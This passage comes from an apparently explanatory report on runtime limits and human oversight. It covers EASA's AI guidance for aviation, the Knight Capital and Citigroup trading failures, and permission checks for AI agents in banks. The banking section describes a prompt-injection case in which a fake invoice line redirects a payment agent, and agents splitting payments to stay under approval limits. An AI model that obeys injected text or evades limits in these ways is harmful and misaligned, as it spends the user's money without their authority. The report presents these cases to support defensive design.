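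The levels describe the authority that designers intend to give a person, but they do not measure whether the person can use it. If MCAS had contained a learned component, its designers could have placed it at Level 2A, because in principle the pilots could override it at any time. EASA acknowledges in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

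A separate scale limits where developers may use machine learning. Civil aviation assigns software a *development assurance level* from A to E according to how much harm a failure could do, with A for catastrophic failures and B for hazardous ones. Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept learned components only at levels C to E, with corresponding limits for air traffic control. Networks trained without labelled examples can be used no higher than level D. EASA will reconsider these limits once it has more experience.

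This restriction keeps learned software away from the most dangerous functions only if developers rate the danger correctly. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which usually corresponds to level C. EASA's restriction would have allowed a learned system with the same rating. An inspector therefore has to test the developer's assumption about how people will respond before accepting the rating.

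EASA also expects developers to handle inputs outside the conditions for which they designed the system. The concept paper calls for monitoring that detects such inputs and for functions that keep the operation safe. EASA acknowledges that detection can be fairly simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for camera images. The same difficulty limits proofs about Boeing's taxiing network. A monitor is therefore easiest to justify when it relies on a separate, simpler sensor, such as radar that measures distance.

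### Where the European rules stand

None of this is binding yet. The concept papers are guidance that developers may use when they seek approval for a particular product. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the formal rulemaking task, RMT.0742, which also responds to the EU AI Act. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them (Levels 1 and 2). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that it also allows controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

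The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned to release it in 2026 but had not done so by September.

Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which covers advanced automation for the first time and adds *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. The consultation ran until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary, describes two forms of oversight in the draft. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor.

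Delegated oversight resembles runtime assurance, but the taxiing monitor checks a single inequality, whereas a pilot watches for anything that might go wrong, including hazards that nobody wrote down. Engineers can verify a substitute for the pilot that covers only a list of known hazards, but it does less than the pilot did. If the substitute needs machine learning to recognise unforeseen hazards, it becomes another component that they cannot fully verify.

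## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the rules on limits and kill switches

A trading system can usually reach a safe state by sending no more orders, whereas an aircraft needs a backup controller because it cannot stop in mid-air. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its system from sending orders, and lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. US law already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight had a limit that would have been reached almost at once, but it had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

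### How the old code restarted

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. A parent order for 10,000 shares might become 100 child orders of 100 shares each. SMARS therefore had to detect when the child orders had filled the parent order, and then stop sending them.

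The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

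In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

Knight still had time to find the mistake before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

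Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. From 212 parent orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 per order.

Staff searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad software release, but it is safe only if someone has checked that the earlier version still works. Here the earlier version contained Power Peg, and new orders still carried the flag. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, this step raised the share of orders handled wrongly from one-eighth to all.

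### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, so they met the first part of the time condition quickly. They took much longer to understand what they were seeing. The position appeared in a holding account, the 33 Account, which mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened and fell behind when volume was high. It also did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them.

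Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. But the firm had no procedure for when to do so, and its technology team tried to repair the system while it was live. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule such as "disconnect first if an account exceeds its limit and nobody can explain why within a minute" would have let them stop the router without waiting for a diagnosis.

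### What a cap would have saved

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion more. Its *gross* position, the sum of the two, was $6.65 billion. That position grew by an average of $148 million a minute, and the final loss was 6.9 per cent of it.

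Suppose that the position grew steadily, that the loss would always have been 6.9 per cent of the gross position, and that software blocked every further order once the position reached a cap:

| Cap on gross position | Time until trading stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.14 million |
| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
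| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The first row shows the limit Knight had actually assigned to the 33 Account. The estimates for low caps are probably too high, because smaller trades move prices less. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

How the firm measures exposure matters as much as the limit it sets. Knight's purchases and short sales largely offset each other, leaving a net position of $350 million at the end, so a $500 million cap on the net position might never have been reached. The cap also has to include orders sent but not yet filled, which Knight's existing position limits left out.

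A firm as large as Knight needs a fairly high cap on its total position, or the cap will interrupt ordinary business. The SEC also pointed to a more precise check, which compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the check blocks the 1,001st. This is a runtime monitor like those used in aircraft, and it would have stopped each of the 212 orders at the right size without anyone having to set a dollar limit.

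### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Its systems must block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed either limit, has a plainly wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate.

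The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. Otherwise, a customer who profits from faster or larger trades could loosen a limit that protects the broker and everyone else in the market. However, National Law Review reports that, according to SEC staff, a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client that is also a broker, only if the client is better placed to operate them and is not trading for its own account.

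Finally, the broker must keep a written description of its controls, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. He had received a report with supporting certificates from eight senior employees, which contained a similar error.

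Better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the loss, since everyone who signed believed that Knight complied. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS itself failed. Some staff thought that certain reviews required them only to confirm that a control existed. A certificate gives an executive a personal reason to ask for evidence, but it is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing as the basis for the certificate.

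Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to trade and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It eventually paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### The EU's rules and the kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers trading algorithms from development to shutdown. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

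Before release, the firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm also sets limits on how many instruments the algorithm may trade, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on how many exchanges it may send them to. The firm must record what each material change was, when it was made, and who made and approved it. Such a record would have helped Knight's staff only if they had also compared it with the software on each server.

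During trading, software must block orders outside set price ranges or above a maximum value or volume, and cap the number of messages the firm sends. It must also count how often a strategy has been applied. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. This repetition limit addresses a failure like Knight's most directly, because repetition triggers it regardless of the cause.

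If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so a trader cannot overrule the limit alone. Each exception is temporary, covers only a specific trade and is allowed only in exceptional circumstances.

Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades, took on $12 million in unwanted positions and lost $850,000 every five seconds. An alert that fast would still have been useful, but only if somebody acted on it.

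The *kill function* lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange. It cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions and, on the same assumptions as before, lost about $51 million. The firm also has to block new orders, or a faulty algorithm will replace the cancelled ones.

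Every year, the firm must assess its own systems and write a validation report. The firm's internal audit department, if it has one, checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems and controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This test can show that the controls keep working under load but not that they detect wrong orders, so a firm also needs to feed deliberate errors through them.

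### Circuit breakers

The limits above act on one firm's orders, whereas an exchange's *circuit breaker* pauses trading when prices move too far, whoever moved them. In the United States, exchanges normally pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They pause again at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single share. In Europe, exchanges set their own thresholds, and RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert when its algorithm triggers a circuit breaker.

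A market-wide circuit breaker was unlikely to stop Knight's trading, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others. Such a breaker also cannot distinguish an error from bad news, so it interrupts legitimate trading along with the faulty orders. Its main advantage is that no trading firm can loosen its limits.

| Control | Who sets it | Who or what triggers it | What shows that it works |
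|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-trade limits | The broker | Software, before the order leaves | Written description, annual review and chief executive's certificate |
| EU pre-trade limits | The trading firm | Software; only designated staff can authorise an exception | Annual validation report and stress tests |
| EU kill function | The trading firm, in its policy on use | Staff with access to it | Annual tests of the function and of shutdown procedures |
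| Circuit breaker | The exchange, under its regulator's rules | A price movement | The public record of trading halts |

The firm itself produces the first three records, which regulators then inspect. Only the circuit breaker leaves evidence that any outsider can check against market prices.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years after Knight's failure, a mistake at Citigroup's London business showed how much can pass through a system with many limits. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of the field for value. This created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total. The software was again conventional. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the orders through Citigroup's systems, with rounded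 values:

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Blocked automatically on entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Began trading, then suspended automatically | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest of the order. That was 0.3 per cent of the erroneous basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

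The firm distinguished *hard blocks*, which traders could not override, from *soft blocks*, which they could. One hard block stopped any single order above $2 billion, but none applied to the whole basket, so the limit on single orders would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion. MCAS had the same weakness, since its limit applied to each movement of the stabiliser, not to the total movement. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that one in London would have prevented the incident. Even that block would limit the damage from errors without detecting them all, since it would pass a basket 69 times the size the trader intended.

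The soft blocks put a human in the loop twice, because nothing could proceed without the trader's approval. One pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible, and the trader overrode them without scrolling down. A second window showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader had checked the size of the basket, but the field showing it was not working. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. The soft block on the whole basket also lacked data and could not show the total. Both checks should have stopped the trade when they could not calculate its value.

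Monitoring did not help either. The desk that normally watched such trades was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade. The trader had noticed an unexpected position at 9.07 but took several attempts to cancel the orders and only succeeded at 9.10 and 30 seconds. At the average rate of sale, about a quarter of the $1.4 billion in sales took place in those last three and a half minutes.

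The execution algorithm helped limit the damage by spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which gave people time to react, as the flow limiter on the infusion pump did. Another control suspended an order if the share price moved too far from its starting point. In March 2020, Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and it never reviewed the change. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more orders.

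The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. The two authorities fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

The PRA also describes an earlier case in which a limit helped cause a loss. In May 2018, a client wanted to transfer a large shareholding to Citigroup, which required matching orders to buy and sell 3.5 million shares at the closing price. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff saw only that the purchase had been rejected. They split it in two to fit under the limit, but only the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning,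 and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A control has to block or release two actions together if they are safe only as a pair.

### Trading systems that learn

After the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries, in which Citigroup sold some of the shares, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

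The briefing is not binding, but it explains how supervisors should apply the existing rules to machine learning. Firms should consider retesting an algorithm after certain changes, including retraining a learned component. They should also watch for small recalibrations that add up to a material, untested change. For example, if a model's typical order grows by 3 per cent at each of 20 recalibrations, it ends up 81 per cent larger. A firm can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with the version just before it.

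The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* summarises the guidance on limits. Where possible, firms should write hard blocks into the code. Trading, risk management and compliance staff should help to set these blocks, and should consider the full range of signals a model might produce, including those from reinforcement learning and generative AI. Compliance staff should understand how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. These expectations suit learned systems because a cap on order size works the same way whether a fixed rule or a neural network generated the order.

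### When many firms sell together

Limits on individual firms cannot catch a problem that arises when many firms act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that wider use of similar AI models could lead firms to take correlated positions and respond to stress in the same way. If falling prices led them all to sell, their sales would push prices down further.

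Let *k* be the further fall in price, in percentage points, caused by the sales that follow each fall of one point. An initial fall of *s* leads to another of *ks*, then *k*²*s*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

s + ks + k²s + … = s / (1 − k).

Suppose 80 firms use similar models, and each responds to a one-point fall by selling enough to push the price down another 0.01 points. Then *k* is 0.8, and an initial fall of 1 per cent becomes 5 per cent. Each firm's own sales account for only 0.05 points of the fall, so all 80 could stay within their limits and pass their annual tests. The US market-wide circuit breaker would not trigger either, because its first threshold is 7 per cent. If only 30 of the firms used such a model, *k* would be 0.3 and the total fall about 1.4 per cent.

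This calculation leaves out buyers attracted by the lower prices, who often end such a fall in real markets. It also assumes that the models react alike. Similar training data makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Conventional strategies can produce the same feedback if enough firms use them.

Kill switches could make a correlated fall worse. RTS 6 requires each firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions, but a firm can test only its own withdrawal. If 80 firms stop at once, many of the buyers disappear too. To estimate *k* in advance, a supervisor could give many firms the same simulated price fall, have each firm run it through its own models, and add up the resulting orders. No single firm could run this test, because it would need its competitors' models.

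## AI agents in banks: permissions enforced outside the model

Knight's order router only sent orders, so a cap on them would have limited most of the damage it could do. An AI agent in a bank may read a customer's email, look up an account, fill in a form and send a payment, in a sequence that nobody specified beforehand. Engineers therefore check each action separately when the agent attempts it, using code that the model cannot change.

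### Why nobody can list the actions in advance

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts today's agents with older ones that chose from a fixed set of actions. In today's agents, a language model turns a plain-language request into a plan, picks tools by reading their descriptions, and revises the plan as results come in. A *tool* is any function outside the model that the model can call, such as a database search or a payment service. One study cited in the paper counted 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

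An agent that makes five calls with 20 tools available can choose from 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences of tools, not counting the names and amounts it fills in. A bank can't approve every sequence in advance, but it can list the 20 tools and set conditions for each.

An agent also has more chances to make a mistake in a long plan. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time.

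The conditions are easier to enforce if the agent has to make a *typed* call, which names an operation and gives its details in a fixed format. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) compares such calls with operating a computer through its screen. Code can check the amount in a typed payment call against a limit. If the agent clicks buttons on a web page instead, the code first has to work out which click will send money.

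### One payment from request to log

Suppose a bakery owner asks her bank's agent to pay the latest invoice from her oven repair firm. The invoice is in her email and comes to 2,400 euros. The agent may pay only accounts on her supplier list, and it needs her approval for any payment over 1,000 euros. The steps below take the design that Sohail and Haider built for customer-management software and apply it to a bank.

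The model reads the email and proposes an action called "pay supplier", with fields for the account to debit, the payee, the amount and the invoice number. It has no password or key for the payment system, so it can only propose the payment.

Separate code then checks the proposal's format. If the invoice number is missing, the code reports this so that the model can correct the proposal. Next, the code identifies the agent and the person it is acting for, and checks whether that person may pay from this account. It compares the payee with the list and the amount with the limit. Because 2,400 euros is over the limit, the code holds the payment and shows the owner the details.

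Once she approves, the code repeats the permission checks and passes the stored payment to the bank's ordinary payment service, which applies the same rules as for any other customer. The log might read:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Agent proposes to pay €2,400 to the oven repairer for invoice 734 |
| 10:02:01 | Code confirms format, identity, permission and payee |
| 10:02:01 | Code holds the payment because it exceeds €1,000 |
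| 10:09:30 | Owner approves |
| 10:09:31 | Code repeats the checks and sends the payment |

In a note on AI agents in payments, the IMF similarly separates forming an intention, authorising it and settling the payment, and treats fixed rules as essential in parts of that chain. The model can help interpret the request without having any control over the money.

### Whose authority the agent uses

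The code has to check the authority of the person who made the request as well as the agent's own. Suppose a shop assistant at the bakery may view the account but not pay from it. If the agent holds the owner's permissions and the code checks only those, the shop assistant could ask the agent to make a payment that the bank would refuse if he requested it himself. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy problem*.

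An email can cause a similar problem. A fraudster might send a fake invoice with the line "our bank details have changed, please use this account", and the model may treat that line as an instruction. This is a form of *prompt injection*, which Surapani and colleagues describe as a way around authorisation because the model acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. In the example, the list of payees stops the payment even if the model follows the instruction. It would not stop a listed supplier from billing 900 euros for work worth 300.

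Limits on single actions also leave a gap that trading firms and aircraft designers have already encountered. The agent could split the 2,400 euros into three transfers of 800, each below the limit, without the owner being asked to approve any of them. The code therefore has to add up the agent's payments to each supplier each day.

Even a limit on the total can fail if several agents share it. For example, the agent may have paid a supplier 400 euros today when two helper agents each propose another 500 at the same moment. If both checks read the total as 400, both payments pass, and the supplier receives 1,400. The code has to reserve the amount as part of the check, so that the next check reads a total of 900.

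Some combinations of actions are harmful even when there are no amounts to add up. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's file and to send email, but it should not email the file to a stranger. To prevent this, the system must track where information came from and where it may go. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects and enforcement at the moment of action as the field's main unresolved gaps.

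### Withdrawing permission partway through a task

Whether a user can stop an agent partway through a task depends on when the code checks permissions. Sohail and Haider found that early versions of their system worked out a user's permissions once, at the start of a session, and missed later changes. The finished system recalculates them when the user's role or workspace changes, and checks them again immediately before each action. If an owner asks the agent to pay 40 invoices and withdraws permission after the tenth, the eleventh payment fails.

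Delays can also come from the credentials an agent carries. Suppose the bank gives the agent a digital pass that is valid for an hour, and the payment service accepts any pass that has not expired. An agent that takes six seconds per action, the average for routine tasks in Sohail and Haider's trials, could make up to 600 payments after the owner has withdrawn her permission. With a 30-second pass, the agent could make about five. The service could also check before every payment whether the pass has been revoked, which would remove the delay but make all payments depend on that check being available.

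Revocation has to apply to payments that the owner has approved but the bank has not yet sent, and to any helper agents that received part of her authority. It cannot recover money that the bank has already sent.

Revoking an agent's permission partway through a task can itself cause harm. For example, an agent moving the bakery's rent payments to a new landlord may have cancelled the old standing order but not yet set up the new one. If the owner revokes its permission at that point, the rent goes unpaid. Designers can prevent this by making the two changes take effect together or not at all.

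### What an approval prompt has to show

Many agents request approval with a short question such as "allow this action?" The bakery owner could answer yes or no, but she would not know whom the agent was about to pay, how much, or why it had chosen that account, so she could not tell whether the payment was a mistake.

In Sohail and Haider's system, the approval screen lists the planned actions. The user can approve them all, remove one, or cancel everything. An approval applies only to actions proposed in the same conversation. When a user wanted to update John's phone number and the database held three clients called John, the system displayed all three and waited for the user to choose one.

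A bank would need two further safeguards. Code should generate the text the owner reads before approving, using the stored payment, because a model that has confused two suppliers may describe a payment to the right one when the stored payment would go to the other. The approval should also lapse if any detail of the payment changes afterwards.

Sohail and Haider's log records how long each request waited for approval, which can help show whether people read the screen. An owner who approves a list of 40 payments in one second has not checked them, but a long wait may only mean that she was away from the screen. The study counted how often the system stopped for approval, not how often a person spotted a wrong action. Even people who look can miss errors, and reviewers of medical images miss many of them.

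Frequent approvals are also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. If oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut variable costs by at least 35 per cent. The figure covers only this one use, and the letter's author works for the database company MongoDB. Still, he sensibly proposes that banks decide where to put a person based on the customer impact, the money at risk, the uncertainty and whether the action can be undone, and then collect evidence that the person changes outcomes.

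### Did more freedom produce more failure?

Sohail and Haider conclude from their trials that giving the model more freedom "produced more failure". They ran the same 25 tasks on two versions of their system, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One version had every safety layer. In the other, the model could see actions the user was not permitted to take, the added layer did not validate proposals, and the system approved multi-step plans automatically. The business application kept its own permission checks in both versions.

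The 23 tasks completed with the layers and the 17 completed without them break down as follows. A correct refusal counts as a completed task.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed with all layers | Completed with layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| User lacks permission | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Request leaves out details | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Name fits several records | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several steps | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Record belongs to another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
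| Ordinary request | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Action not yet released to the agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Six tasks succeeded only with the layers on, and none succeeded only with them off. If the two versions were equally good and the tasks independent, all six differences would favour the same version about 3 per cent of the time. But five of the six come from two kinds of task that Sohail and Haider chose because they expected them to cause trouble. They also ran each task only once per version. The result is good evidence that the layers help with ambiguous names and multi-step work, but weak evidence about their effect on ordinary office work.

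The explanation is also less certain than the conclusion suggests, because switching off the layers gave the model more freedom but also removed the pause between planning and acting and the precise error messages. When a user asked to create a client and gave only a name, the full system's error message listed the missing fields, and one more exchange completed the request. The version without the layers returned a general error, and the model guessed values until its third attempt succeeded. A version with full freedom and good error messages might have done much better. Sohail and Haider left tests of the separate layers for later work.

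In the tasks that tested permissions, the added layers made no difference to safety because the application's own checks stopped all three unauthorised actions. The layers had modest drawbacks. Ordinary actions took about 6 seconds instead of 4.5, and a person had to step in during eight of the 25 tasks. Sohail and Haider say that both versions were at least 13 times as fast as manual work, but they took the manual times from industry figures rather than measuring them. The rules can also contain mistakes. An incomplete specification for updating client records made the system reject five valid attempts in a row. The tests used customer-management software and a small model, so nobody knows how the comparison would turn out with a stronger model in a bank.

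### Measuring whether an agent asks for help

Limits on payees and amounts do not depend on the agent's judgement. But in advisory work, where the danger is a confident wrong answer, the agent often has to recognise that a case needs a person. Two measures describe how well it does this. *Escalation precision* is the share of escalated cases that needed a person. *Escalation recall* is the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated.

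Suppose a bank's agent handles 1,000 customer questions, of which 50 need a person. It escalates 80, including 40 of the 50. The table compares it with two agents that use no judgement at all:

| Agent | Escalated | Needed a person | Precision | Recall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80 | 40 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Escalates everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Escalates nothing | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 95% |

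The selective agent makes 50 wrong decisions, of which 40 are needless escalations and 10 are missed ones. The agent that never asks for help also makes 50 wrong decisions, so a bank that compared only the share of correct decisions would rate the two equal. When recall is low, the agent answers customers in cases it should have escalated. Low precision gives reviewers many easy cases, which may make them less attentive to the hard ones.

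*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* measures both with REGLLM, Dipankar Sarkar's test system. REGLLM's agent answers questions about the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It can search the rules, cite one, answer, or escalate the question to a qualified person. About a quarter of the questions call for escalation, for example because the customer wants a guarantee or a legal opinion. Fixed rules outside the agent act as gates. One gate blocks any answer that cites no FCA rule and escalates the question instead.

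Sarkar first tried the gates on 12 questions, using a simple word-matching program in place of a language model. With the gates, unsafe actions fell from four to one (from a share of 0.33 to 0.08), and both precision and recall for escalation rose from 0 to 0.67. If exactly three of the questions, a quarter, needed a person, the program with gates escalated two of them and one question it could have answered.

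He then ran a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, twice on the same eight questions with the same settings. Recall was 1.0 in one run and 0.5 in the other. Two of the eight questions needed escalation, so the runs differed by a single question. Extra training on answer quality seemed to halve recall in the first run and double it in the second. Training specifically on escalation made no measurable difference.

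The gates never fired in either run because the model cited a rule every time it answered, and they checked only that a citation was there. A requirement that catches a crude program can miss a model that has learned what an acceptable answer looks like. Sarkar concludes that the gates also need to detect when a question lies outside the agent's competence, which is much harder to write as a fixed rule.

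Samples this small establish very little. One unsafe action in 12 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 38 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that escalates two cases out of two could still have a true recall as low as 16 per cent. To show with the same confidence that an agent misses fewer than 5 per cent of the cases that need a person, a bank would have to test it on 59 such cases without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). That would take 236 test questions if a quarter of them need escalation, or about 5,900 real questions if one in 100 does.

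The labels are another weakness, because Sarkar generated them from templates and no compliance professional checked them. Experts may disagree about which questions need a person, and the more they disagree, the less meaningful recall is. Sarkar presents the variation between runs as his main finding. He concludes that the gates helped the word-matching program but does not claim that they helped the language model.

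### Singapore's framework, guidelines and runtime checks

Singapore has gone further than most countries in specifying what such an architecture should do. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary framework for all sectors, on 22 January 2026. The website Claw Times, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists its four parts: bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that version 1.5, released on 20 May, added material on access controls, monitoring and human approval for agents that work in physical spaces.

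The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told Parliament that organisations should designate oversight roles and match their controls to a system's risks and level of autonomy. In May, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to replace the voluntary framework with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026).

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, began consulting on guidelines for managing AI risk. In the draft, MAS asked for controls in proportion to the risk of each use, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt.

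The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026 and that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. According to the tracker, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028. The draft treats testing and monitoring as life-cycle controls. If the final text does the same, banks will have two years from the date of issue before the expectations most relevant to an agent's daily work apply.

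Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS published on 3 July, is the most detailed of the Singapore documents and the least binding. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, so that no action takes effect unless someone has declared and authorised it and the system has assessed it. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and does not indicate what future guidance will contain.

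PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes four components: a record of what each agent is and may do, a store of the rules that apply to it, an engine that checks proposed actions against those rules, and an audit log. Every action has one of four outcomes, which would apply to the bakery like this:

| Outcome under SAFR | Example |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead automatically | €180 to the usual flour supplier |
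| Goes ahead, flagged for review | €900 to the same supplier, five times the usual bill |
| Waits for a person | €2,400 to the oven repairer |
| Denied | Any sum to an account that is not on the list |

Reviewers can correct a database entry after the event, but a flagged payment may be impossible to recall by the time anyone reads the flag. A bank should therefore let an agent's action go through with a flag for later review only if it can undo the action or is willing to lose the sum involved.

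SAFR is meant for agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, according to Fintech News Singapore. A checkpoint can verify the size of a loan and the authority to grant it, but those fields don't show whether the agent judged the applicant fairly. Zhu and Cai also caution that a technical specification is not evidence that systems built to it comply, so a bank that adopts SAFR still has to show that its own checkpoint cannot be bypassed.

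### Regulators' doubts about a human in the loop

MAS said it designed SAFR for agents that work at speeds "beyond practical human oversight", according to Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, also questioned in May whether a human in the loop is a good tool for governing AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more.

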